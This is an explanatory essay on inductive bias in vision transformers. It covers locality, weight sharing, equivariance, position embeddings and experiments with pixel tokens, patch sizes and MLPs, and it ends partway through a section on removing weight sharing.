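# Can vision transformers learn the spatial structure of images from data alone?

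## Convolution, attention and built-in assumptions about images

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "fire engine". Since about 2012, nearly all the good ones have been neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a series of simple arithmetic layers. Training adjusts the numerical weights in these layers until the network labels example images correctly. For most of that time the dominant design was the convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. This design has two assumptions built in before training, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and combines information from them using self-attention, an operation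 borrowed from language models. Very little in the ViT's design refers to the layout of an image, yet with enough training images it matches or beats convolutional networks. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how far it learns the spatial facts that a convolutional network starts with, how much data it needs to learn them, and whether building them in would help anyway.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

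Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it has seen the data. Every learner needs it, as a toy example shows. Suppose images have three pixels, each black or white, so that only eight images exist. A learner is given the label "cat" or "not cat" for five of them and must predict the labels of the other three. Eight complete labellings agree with the five known labels, and each unseen image is "cat" in four of them and "not cat" in the other four. The data therefore favour neither label, and the learner needs an assumption to choose between them, for instance that the label depends only on the middle pixel.

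The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s make this general. Wolpert and Schaffer proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount this result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. In their view, it is not a reason to tailor each model to its subject, as people often infer, because nearly all the problems in that average are random noise that no short program could describe, while real datasets compress well. They also reshaped tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into "images", gave them to convolutional networks, and could still prove that the networks generalised. Part of what makes a convolutional network work is therefore a general preference for simple solutions, which is not specific to images. A ViT can have that preference too, but it mostly lacks the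 image-specific part.

A symmetry built into an architecture holds exactly, whereas a model that had to learn it from examples would have it only approximately. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, describes a network for graphs with a built-in symmetry, where the measured error in the symmetry is exactly 0.0 for any weights and without any training data.

### Locality and weight sharing

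In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, each output is a weighted sum of every input pixel, and nothing marks which pixels are neighbours. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with scrambled images. If the pixels of every training and test image are scrambled in the same fixed way, a fully connected network retrained on them reaches the same accuracy as before, although the images now look like static to a person. The scrambling does affect a convolutional network, because its filters now combine unrelated pixels.

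Two separate assumptions lie between these designs. Locality is the assumption that nearby pixels are more related than distant ones, so that a layer should first compute features from small neighbourhoods. Weight sharing means using the same learned weights at every position. Counting weights keeps them apart. Take a layer that maps a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to a map of the same size, so that there are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs:

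| | Each output has its own weights | All outputs share weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each output sees the whole image | 1,048,576 | 3,969 |
| Each output sees a 3 by 3 window | 9,216 | 9 |

The fully connected layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights. A layer that is local but doesn't share weights has nine per output, or 9,216 in total (windows that extend past the border are padded with zeros). Sharing the same nine weights across all positions gives an ordinary convolutional filter. A layer that shares weights without being local has 63 × 63 weights, because each weight depends only on the offset between input and output, which runs from −31 to 31 in each direction.

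A network with fewer weights should need fewer training examples, and *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) proves how many fewer in an artificial case. Each "image" consists of *k* patches of *d* numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern with a plus or minus sign, and the other patches contain only noise. The network has to learn to report the sign. Trained by methods like gradient descent, a fully connected network needs at least on the order of *k*²*d* examples. A locally connected network, which has windows but does not share weights between them, needs at least about *kd* and at most about *k*(*k* + *d*). A convolutional network needs about *k* + *d*. With 100 patches of 100 numbers, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise level, that is a million examples for the fully connected network, ten to twenty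 thousand for the locally connected one and two hundred for the convolutional one. The fully connected network needs one factor of *k* to find out where the patches are and another to learn the pattern separately in each. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second. Unlike in photographs, the pattern here always falls exactly inside one window, and the networks have only one hidden layer, so I would expect the direction of these differences to carry over, but not the ratios.

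### Equivariance and invariance

Weight sharing matters because of how the layer then behaves when the image moves. A function *f* is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output as it was:

$$f(\text{shift } x) = \text{shift } f(x) \quad \text{(equivariance)}, \qquad f(\text{shift } x) = f(x) \quad \text{(invariance)}.$$

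Take a row of seven pixels and a filter that adds, at each position, the left neighbour, twice the pixel itself and the right neighbour:

| Input | Filter output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 3 1 0 0 0 | 0 3 7 5 1 0 0 | 7 |
| 0 0 0 3 1 0 0 (shifted by one) | 0 0 3 7 5 1 0 | 7 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 3 (shifted by four) | 0 0 0 0 0 3 6 | 6 |

The output shifts with the input from the first row to the second (equivariance), and its largest value stays at 7 (invariance). A layer with unshared weights has neither property. For example, a layer that multiplies each pixel by its position number turns the first input into 0 0 9 4 0 0 0 and the second into 0 0 0 12 5 0 0.

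Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. They also explain that a network should not become invariant too early, because later layers cannot determine whether features are in the right arrangement once their positions are lost. Classifiers therefore usually keep equivariant maps through most of their layers and discard position near the end.

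For layers that take weighted sums, weight sharing and translation equivariance are equivalent. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* proves the less obvious direction, that equivariance implies sharing, using an image with a single bright pixel. The layer's output for this image is exactly the weights attached to that pixel. If the pixel moves, equivariance requires the same output, shifted to match, so the weights at the new position must equal those at the old one. Locality does not follow from either property, and Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, calls it an independent design choice.

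In the third row of the table, a shift by four moves the second bright pixel out of the frame, and the largest output drops. The proofs assume an infinite grid, but real images have borders, so ordinary convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant, as *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) notes. Many also skip positions between layers to save computation, which restricts the property to shifts by multiples of the step size. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) found that filters in modern networks draw on such large regions that the network can use the borders to determine absolute position anywhere in the image. Removing that information helped most on small datasets. The usual contrast, in which convolutional networks have the symmetry and transformers have to learn it, therefore overstates how fully convolutional networks have it.

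### Self-attention

Self-attention operates on a list of tokens, each of them a vector of numbers. In a ViT a token usually stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer for machine translation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

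Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for how much the second token should contribute to the first token's output. Dividing the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the queries and keys, stops them from growing with *d*. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and scales each row to sum to one. A token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by that token's row of scaled scores. A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

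The weights of a convolutional filter are tied to particular relative positions and stay fixed after training. Attention computes its weights from the content of each image, and any token can use information from any other within one layer. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is a good reason to use patches rather than pixels as tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

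The attention formula contains no term for position. To see the effect of this, suppose three tokens are the single numbers A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2. If the keys and values equal the tokens and the queries are the tokens times ln 2, the exponentiated score between two tokens *x* and *y* is 2 to the power *xy*.

| Token | Unscaled weights on A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
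| B | 1, 2, 4 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| C | 1, 4, 16 | 36/21 = 1.71 |

If we now present the tokens in the order C, A, B, each still has the same three partners with the same scores, so the outputs are 1.71, 1.00 and 1.43, the same numbers as before in the new order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general proof. Reordering the tokens reorders the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, which reorders the rows and columns of the score matrix in the same way. Softmax acts on each row separately and preserves this reordering, and the reordering of the columns then cancels against that of the rows of *V*. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) describes the result as treating an image as a "bag of pixels".

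The standard way to make attention depend on token order is to add a position embedding, a vector that marks each token's place. If we add 1 to the second token in the toy case, the outputs for A, B and C are 1.33, 1.94 and 1.94 in the order A, B, C, and 1.50, 1.50 and 1.67 in the order C, A, B. But *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* also points out that when every position has its own embedding, a model has to learn to recognise the same pattern separately at each position. Weight sharing avoids this repeated learning.

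### Pre-training and the three datasets

Researchers usually train a large vision model first on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then briefly on the target task (fine-tuning). To fine-tune, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace the final layer, which maps features to the old labels, with a new one that has one output per class in the new task, and then continue training. The model starts fine-tuning with the spatial regularities it learned in pre-training, so even if it does well on a target task with a thousand images, it may have learned spatial structure from millions of others.

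Three labelled datasets recur in this literature. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which contains it, has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. JFT-300M has about 303 million images in 18,000 classes and is private to Google, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments that depend on it.

### The dispute

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" with datasets of 14 million to 300 million images. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, without strong regularisation, their models scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With more than 14 million images, they found learning from data to be "sufficient, even beneficial". It could be beneficial because more data cannot correct a fixed assumption that is slightly false, such as the assumption that position doesn't matter. In a passport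 photograph, a dark spot near the top is probably an eye, but the same spot lower down is a nostril. There is also a practical case for learning from data. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, observes that developers' time is often scarcer than computing power, and that relaxing or dropping exact symmetry has become common in practice.

The opposing view is that built-in structure saves data and compute at every scale, because a model doesn't have to use examples or weights to learn a symmetry it already has. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) discusses the usual quantitative form of this claim, a saving equal to the number of transformations in the symmetry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained models to predict the forces between atoms and found that error fell more steeply with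 compute for equivariant models, so their advantage widened with scale. They conclude that models should not be left to discover such symmetries themselves. This is good evidence against a general law that scale makes built-in structure redundant, but weaker evidence about photographs, because pictures obey shift symmetry only roughly, while physics obeys rotational symmetry exactly.

The most direct recent test on images found mixed evidence for built-in assumptions. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified a modern convolutional network so that its features respond exactly to quarter-turns of the image. Trained from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, it beat the ordinary version by 10.26 percentage points on average, with a sixth of the weights. The advantage shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in data, a trend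 that would bring it to zero near 267,000 images. But after pre-training on ImageNet-1k, the ordinary network led by 2.84 points.

I would trust the trend more than the break-even figure. The line was fitted to nine different datasets rather than to subsets of one, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of subject matter. The break-even figure is also an extrapolation, since the line crosses zero just beyond the largest dataset. The equivariant network has fewer weights, which may hold it back when data are plentiful. Its built-in symmetry is rotation, which ordinary convolutional networks also lack. Oddly, the gain was largest on aircraft photographs (27.87 points), where up and down are obvious, and tiny on microscope slides of tissue (1.85 points), which have no right way up, so the benefit did not come simply from matching a symmetry of the dataset.

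In *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026) accept that large ViTs can learn locality from large datasets, but argue for building it in when the model or dataset is small. Their method weakens attention between patches that lie far apart along several paths through the image. It raised accuracy by up to 8.7% on individual fine-tuning tasks with 1,000 examples each, but by at most 0.9% when they pre-trained small models on ImageNet-1k.

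### Three questions that often run together

People on both sides of the debate conflate three questions: whether a vision transformer can represent the spatial structure of images, whether it learns to do so in training, and whether its accuracy depends on that structure. Evidence on one settles little about the others.

The easiest question to answer is whether self-attention can represent convolution. Cordonnier and colleagues proved in 2020 that weights exist that make self-attention behave like convolution, a result that Dive into Deep Learning's *Transformers for Vision* also reports. For a 3 by 3 window, each of the nine offsets gets its own head, which puts all its attention on the one neighbour at that offset, and the learned matrices act as the filter weights.

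Training may not arrive at such weights. A fully connected layer can also represent every convolution, if most of its 1,048,576 weights are zero and the same nine values repeat in the right places. Lahoti and colleagues therefore stress that there would be no gap in data requirements between fully connected and convolutional networks if the training algorithm were free to do anything, since it could imitate a convolutional network. The gap appears with algorithms like gradient descent, where nothing makes training start from convolutional weights. To find out what a trained model has learned, one has to inspect its position embeddings and attention weights, or shift its inputs and observe the outputs.

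Testing whether a network depends on a spatial structure requires altering that structure and measuring the effect. Hölzl and colleagues replaced the separate weights for the four orientations in their trained classifiers with the average of the four, which removes orientation and leaves the rest intact. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points in the networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 in the pre-trained ones, so the classifiers were still using orientation even where their architecture no longer outperformed the alternatives. Comparing final accuracies cannot show this dependence, because a ViT that matches a convolutional network on ImageNet may have learned the same spatial regularities or different ones that work equally well on those test images.

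## The spatial assumptions a vision transformer keeps, and what happens without them

Following one image through a ViT shows where its design still contains assumptions about the layout of images.

### From image to label

The "Base" version of the ViT cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix *E* to get a token, which in the Base version also has 768 numbers. All 196 patches go through the same matrix. The model then puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the list and adds a separate position embedding to each of the 197 tokens:

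$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Twelve layers follow. Each has its own weights and consists of two steps:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is self-attention with twelve heads, and it is the only step in which tokens exchange information. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately with the same weights. LN, or layer normalisation, rescales the numbers in each token to a standard range. The model adds each step's input back to its output, so the step only has to compute a correction to that input. After the last layer, a classifier computes the label from the class token alone, so attention has to move all the relevant information from the patches into that token.

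### What the model assumes before training

Dosovitskiy and colleagues identify two points where they put in knowledge of the two-dimensional grid by hand. The first is when they cut the image into patches, which treats the 256 pixels in each square as a unit. The second arises only when they fine-tune at a higher resolution than they used in pre-training. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 1,024 patches, but the pre-trained model has position embeddings for only 196, so they lay the 196 vectors out on their 14 by 14 grid and interpolate to fill a 32 by 32 grid. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, point out that this interpolation is also a locality assumption, because it gives neighbouring positions similar embeddings.

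The model also shares weights between positions. The projection *E* has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. A separate projection for each of the 196 patches would need about 116 million, more than the 86 million in the whole model. If an image shifts by 16 pixels, the contents of each patch move to the next position and the projected tokens move with them, so the projection is translation equivariant for shifts by whole patches. The position embeddings break this equivariance because they add a different vector at each position.

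These embeddings start as random vectors, one for each patch in reading order, so they don't initially encode that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried embeddings that encoded each patch's row and column, and saw no significant gain.

| Part of the model | What it assumes about images |
|---|---|
| Square patches | Pixels in the same square belong together |
| One projection for all patches | A pattern means the same in every patch |
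| One set of attention matrices and one MLP per layer for all tokens | A feature means the same wherever it occurs |
| Learned position embeddings | Nothing, before training |
| Interpolation at a new resolution | Neighbouring positions should have similar embeddings |

Square patches are also the same size whatever the image contains, so a patch of plain sky gets as many numbers as a patch with an eye in it. Replacing them with something better is hard. Nguyen and colleagues grouped pixels by similarity with two standard segmentation methods, and got 81.3% and 78.9% on ImageNet-1k against 82.7% with squares. More recently, Gupta, Dandurand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers*, trained a model to select which regions need small patches. It matched the accuracy of an ordinary ViT with 30% fewer tokens, so the benefit so far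 is reduced computation.

The strict alternation of attention and MLP steps is also a built-in assumption, though not a spatial one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) merged the two steps into one in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*. With similar numbers of weights, the merged model clearly beat the ViT at small sizes, but the difference became marginal at large ones.

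### Rotary position embeddings

Some newer models build more of the image grid back in. A prominent example is DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-weight model that Meta trained without labels to produce features for many other tasks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned position embeddings of its predecessors, DINO and DINOv2, with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). According to *What DINO saw* (2026), they apparently did this to stop information about position from leaking into the features.

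RoPE adds nothing to the tokens. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n*, with *R* standing for the rotation and *θ* for the angle per position, the score is

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q) \cdot (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q \cdot (R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k).$$

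The rotation's effect depends only on the difference *n* − *m*. Suppose the angle is 30° per column. A query in column 2 turns by 60° and a key in column 5 by 150°, so the rotation changes the angle between them by 90°. In columns 12 and 15 they turn by 360° and 450°, and the change is again 90°. Image models rotate some pairs of coordinates according to the row and others according to the column.

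This restores the two-dimensional grid and the rule that attention depends on position only through the offset between two patches, both of which learned embeddings lack. As *Active Vision Transformers* (2026) notes, moving the origin of the coordinates therefore does not change the attention. But RoPE does not impose locality. A score is highest when the query and key arrows align, and training can set the offset at which this happens. For example, if the unrotated key lies 90° behind the query, a rotation of 30° per column aligns them when the key is three columns further along.

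In DINOv3, coordinates run from −1 to 1 at every resolution, and Siméoni and colleagues randomly stretched or shrank this range by up to a factor of two during training. This lets the model process images of different sizes without interpolated embeddings. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025) extends the same scheme to the three axes of a medical scan. Smaller models also use RoPE, including some trained on ImageNet-1k alone that *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares with older designs. It is hard to say how much RoPE contributes to DINOv3, because Siméoni and colleagues also changed the model size, patch size and training data.

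### How attention can reproduce a convolution

Scores that depend on relative position are also what self-attention needs to imitate a convolution. In the proof by Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, each token is a single pixel. Each head has a target offset Δ, for example "one pixel to the left", and gives every pixel at offset *δ* from the current one the score

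$$A(\delta) = -\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2 .$$

The score is highest at the target and falls with the squared distance from it, while α sets how sharply. To see that attention can compute this, multiply out the square. Up to a constant, which softmax ignores, the score is the dot product of two short vectors:

$$A(\delta) = -\alpha\,(1,\,-2\Delta_1,\,-2\Delta_2) \cdot (\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\,\delta_1,\,\delta_2) + \text{constant}.$$

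The first vector belongs to the head, and the second describes the relative position of the two pixels. The part of the score that depends on image content has zero weights. After softmax, and away from the borders, the target pixel receives 32% of the attention when α = 1, 97% when α = 5 and more than 99.9% when α = 10. With a large α, the head copies the pixel at its target offset and multiplies it by the head's value weights.

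Three heads with offsets −1, 0 and 1 and value weights 1, 2 and 1 reproduce the filter from the previous section, which adds the left neighbour, twice the pixel itself and the right neighbour. On the input 0 0 3 1 0 0 0, the heads at the third position return 0, 6 and 1, which add up to 7, the same as the filter's output. At the border, a head's target pixel may not exist, so the image needs a margin of zeros.

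A ViT works on patches, and a filter near the edge of a patch needs pixels from the next one. In *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved this by having each head copy an entire neighbouring patch, after which a linear layer picks out the pixels the filter needs. Nine heads are enough for any filter narrower than two patches, whereas with pixel tokens even a 5 by 5 filter takes 25 heads. They also proved that, in general, fewer heads are not enough.

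The original 2020 ViT does not meet the conditions of this proof. Li and colleagues state that their construction fails when the model adds position embeddings to the tokens, because the position part of the score then cannot be separated from the content part. They also assume that each head can carry a whole token, but in ViT-Base each head has 64 numbers and each token has 768. The proof therefore shows what wide attention layers with relative positions can express, but leaves open whether the original ViT can do the same in some other way.

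Cordonnier and colleagues also trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of low-resolution photographs in ten classes, and found that accuracy fell as the networks had more to learn. A six-layer attention network with the score above built in reached 93.8%. This matched ResNet18, a small convolutional network, but took almost six times the computation. Accuracy was 91.8% when the network had to learn its relative position vectors from random starting values, although some heads still learned to attend to single neighbouring pixels. It was 87.1% when the scores also depended on image content. The researchers suspect that this last version was harder to train because it had more weights.

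### Removing position embeddings and shuffling pixels

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much an ordinary ViT depends on its two main sources of spatial information, using ViT-Base on ImageNet-1k at the usual resolution. The model reached 82.8% accuracy with learned position embeddings and 82.7% with fixed sine and cosine embeddings. Without any position embeddings it still reached 81.2%, only 1.6 points lower than with learned ones.

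This is surprising, since a model without position embeddings gives the same output for every arrangement of the 196 patches. A portrait with the mouth above the eyes would get the same label as a normal one, as long as each patch stayed intact. One explanation is that patches of fur, wheel or feather are usually enough to identify an ImageNet class. But the model may also recover part of the layout from the patches themselves, because lines and colours continue from one patch into the next. *Active Vision Transformers* mentions token content as the alternative source of spatial structure. The small drop shows that the model can do without explicit positions, but it may still use the layout.

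For the second test, Nguyen and colleagues swapped random pairs of pixels before cutting the image into patches. The swaps were the same for every training and test image.

| Pairs swapped | Share of all pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.9% | 80.5% |
| 20,000 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 57.6% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 57.2%, but its reported drop of 25.2 points fits 57.6%.) Most of the damage comes at the end. After 20,000 swaps, about 52 of the 256 pixels in each patch are still in place and form a sparse but correct picture, but only about one is left after 25,000. Swaps between nearby pixels did less harm than swaps across the whole image.

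Nguyen and colleagues conclude, correctly, that patches matter much more to a ViT than position embeddings do. But the 25.2-point drop reflects more than the loss of locality. As they note, the shuffle also undermines weight sharing, because the shared projection receives a different jumble of pixels in every patch. A regular rearrangement could separate the two effects. If each token took every fourteenth pixel in both directions, it would be a 16 by 16 thumbnail of the entire image. This would remove locality but keep the arrangement of pixels the same in every token.

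### Single pixels as tokens

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced patches with individual pixels. One shared projection turns each pixel's three colour values into a token, which gets a learned position embedding that starts out random. They used small images to keep the number of tokens manageable. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images, including the test set, in 100 classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 tokens. They shrank ImageNet-1k images to 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 tokens. They compared the pixel models with ViTs of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

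| Dataset | Model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-1k, shrunk | Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-1k, shrunk | Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-1k, shrunk | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Pixel tokens outperformed patches in every comparison. They also reduced the error in estimating depth from a photograph, a task that depends on spatial relations, from 0.80 to 0.72. Shrinking an image normally blends neighbouring pixels, which might have introduced locality, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with a method that copies single pixels instead. The Base model with pixel tokens lost only half a point of accuracy, while the one with patches lost more than five.

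### Why a fixed shuffle cannot hurt the pixel model

The shuffle that lowered the patch model's score by 25 points should make no difference to a model with pixel tokens. If an image has three pixels with values 5, 7 and 9, and the three positions have embeddings *a*, *b* and *c*, then the tokens, leaving out the projection, are 5 + *a*, 7 + *b* and 9 + *c*. Shuffling the pixels into the order 9, 5, 7 changes the tokens to 9 + *a*, 5 + *b* and 7 + *c*. These are the same tokens the original image would have if its embeddings were *b*, *c* and *a*. The rest of the transformer does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the two cases give the same output.

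In general, let the shuffle put pixel *π*(*i*) into position *i*. Then

$$\{\,x_{\pi(i)}E + p_i\,\} = \{\,x_jE + p'_j\,\}, \qquad \text{where } p'_{\pi(i)} = p_i .$$

A model with embeddings *p* on shuffled images computes exactly what a model with embeddings *p′* computes on normal ones, where *p′* is *p* rearranged to undo the shuffle. All embeddings start as independent random draws from the same distribution, so *p′* is just as likely as *p*. Each training step preserves the match because the gradients are rearranged in the same way as the embeddings. Over many runs, shuffled and unshuffled training must therefore give the same range of accuracies, provided any cropping or flipping comes before the shuffle.

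The argument does not hold for patches. Suppose four pixels form two patches, (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₃, *x*₄), with shared projection weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. If a shuffle exchanges *x*₂ and *x*₃, the first token changes from *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ to *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₃. Changing the position embeddings cannot undo this, because the model adds them only after it has combined the pixels. Two kinds of shuffle remain harmless: moving whole patches, and rearranging the pixels inside every patch in the same way. A patch model therefore has built-in information about which pixels share a patch and which pixels hold the same position in different patches.

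A pixel model, by contrast, starts training without any information about which pixels are neighbours. Sharing weights between pixels does not provide this information, because the weights are shared in the same way however the pixels are arranged. If such a model uses the grid, it must have learned it in training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the pixel model's early layers concentrate on small groups of nearby pixels, even more than the patch model's early layers do.

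### What the pixel experiments establish

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that locality is useful for vision but not fundamental to it. The claim that it is not fundamental holds in the sense that a transformer can reach high accuracy without built-in locality. The transformer did so on CIFAR-100, which is tiny by the standards of this field, but training took 2,400 passes over the dataset and used altered copies of the images.

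The experiments are weaker evidence that locality does harm. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels assume very little locality, so the comparison removes only the little that was left. Using pixels as tokens also gives the model four times as many tokens, and sixteen times as many pairs of tokens for attention to compare. On CIFAR-100, most of the advantage of pixel tokens disappeared when both small models were first trained to fill in hidden parts of the same images (87.7% against 87.4%).

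When the number of tokens is fixed, the result reverses. Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 196 and varied the patch size from 16 by 16 pixels on a full-sized image down to single pixels on a 14 by 14 image. Single pixels performed worst because shrinking the image removed so much detail. This may explain the modest results of iGPT, a transformer without built-in locality that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict pixels. It used images with reduced resolution and fewer colours, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues report its best ImageNet accuracy as 72%. ViT then returned to patches, which allowed it to use full-sized images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher resolution, and think patches helped only by making the computation manageable.

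DeepMind's Perceiver (2021) reduced the computation differently. A small set of learned vectors collects information from about 50,000 pixels, and most of the processing then takes place among these vectors. On ImageNet, it performed about as well as a ViT or a standard convolutional network. It does not need patches, but the version with hand-designed position features receives each pixel's coordinates, so it does not have to learn the grid from data.

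### How far smaller patches help

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, filled in the range between 16 by 16 patches and single pixels. They trained ViT-Base on ImageNet-1k images of a fixed size, with a recipe meant for limited data:

| Image size | 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 | 4 by 4 | 2 by 2 | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
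| 128 by 128 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | not tested |

Every reduction helped, but two thirds of the total gain at the smaller size came from the first step. To test whether the gain came from having more tokens, Wang and colleagues kept the patch size fixed and interpolated extra tokens between the existing ones. Going from 64 to 1,024 tokens this way raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while reaching 1,024 tokens with smaller patches raised it by 4.2 points. The gain therefore did not come from extra computation on redundant tokens.

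Their explanation is that patches compress the image and lose information. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026), which uses pixel tokens to measure forest height, also describes patches this way. But lost information cannot be the full explanation. An 8 by 8 patch contains 192 numbers, and ViT-Base turns it into a token of 768, so the projection need not lose anything. Going down to 4 by 4 still added 3.2 points on the small images. A more likely reason is that smaller patches let the model process, compare and weight each part of the image separately from the start. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes the drawback, which is that later layers have more tokens to combine.

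Wang and colleagues estimate that one pass over ImageNet-1k at full resolution takes ViT-Base 0.36 hours on a single A100 graphics processor with 16 by 16 patches, and 968 hours with single pixels. For their usual 300 passes, that is about four and a half days against 33 years. They did train a different model on all 50,176 pixels of a full-sized image, and its accuracy of 84.6% was two points above the same model with 16 by 16 patches. That model is not a ViT, because it replaces attention with Mamba, which needs less computation but processes tokens one after another. The grid therefore has to be turned into a single line, and *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) objects to this.

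Extra computation is sometimes better used on larger images than on smaller patches. With the Mamba-based model, Wang and colleagues compared two ways to quadruple the number of tokens: halving the side of the patches, or keeping 16 by 16 patches and doubling the side of the image. The larger image gave 0.4 points more. That advantage lasts only while enlarging the image adds real detail, which stops at about 490 by 430 pixels for the average ImageNet photograph. Up to that point, it is better to keep the locality assumption and use the computation saved to increase resolution.

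Outside ordinary photographs, the trend is less regular. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) tested medical images of 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy rose from 50% with one patch covering the whole image to 76% with patches of 56 by 56, then stayed nearly level, reaching 78% with patches of 4 by 4. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) trained ViTs to predict how easily fluid flows through a material from black-and-white images of its pores. The ViTs failed to learn when patches shrank from 16 by 16 to 8 by 8. The paper attributes this to the small amount of information in each patch, but unsuitable training settings could also be the cause, since Nguyen and colleagues had to halve the learning rate to keep pixel models stable.

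### Removing weight sharing as well

All the transformers above still use the same weights for every token. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) studies networks that drop this weight sharing too. Its MLPs flatten a 64 by 64 pixel image into a list of 12,288 numbers and pass it through fully connected layers. As with the pixel transformer, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference.

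| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no pre-training | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Larger MLP, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, no pre-training | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

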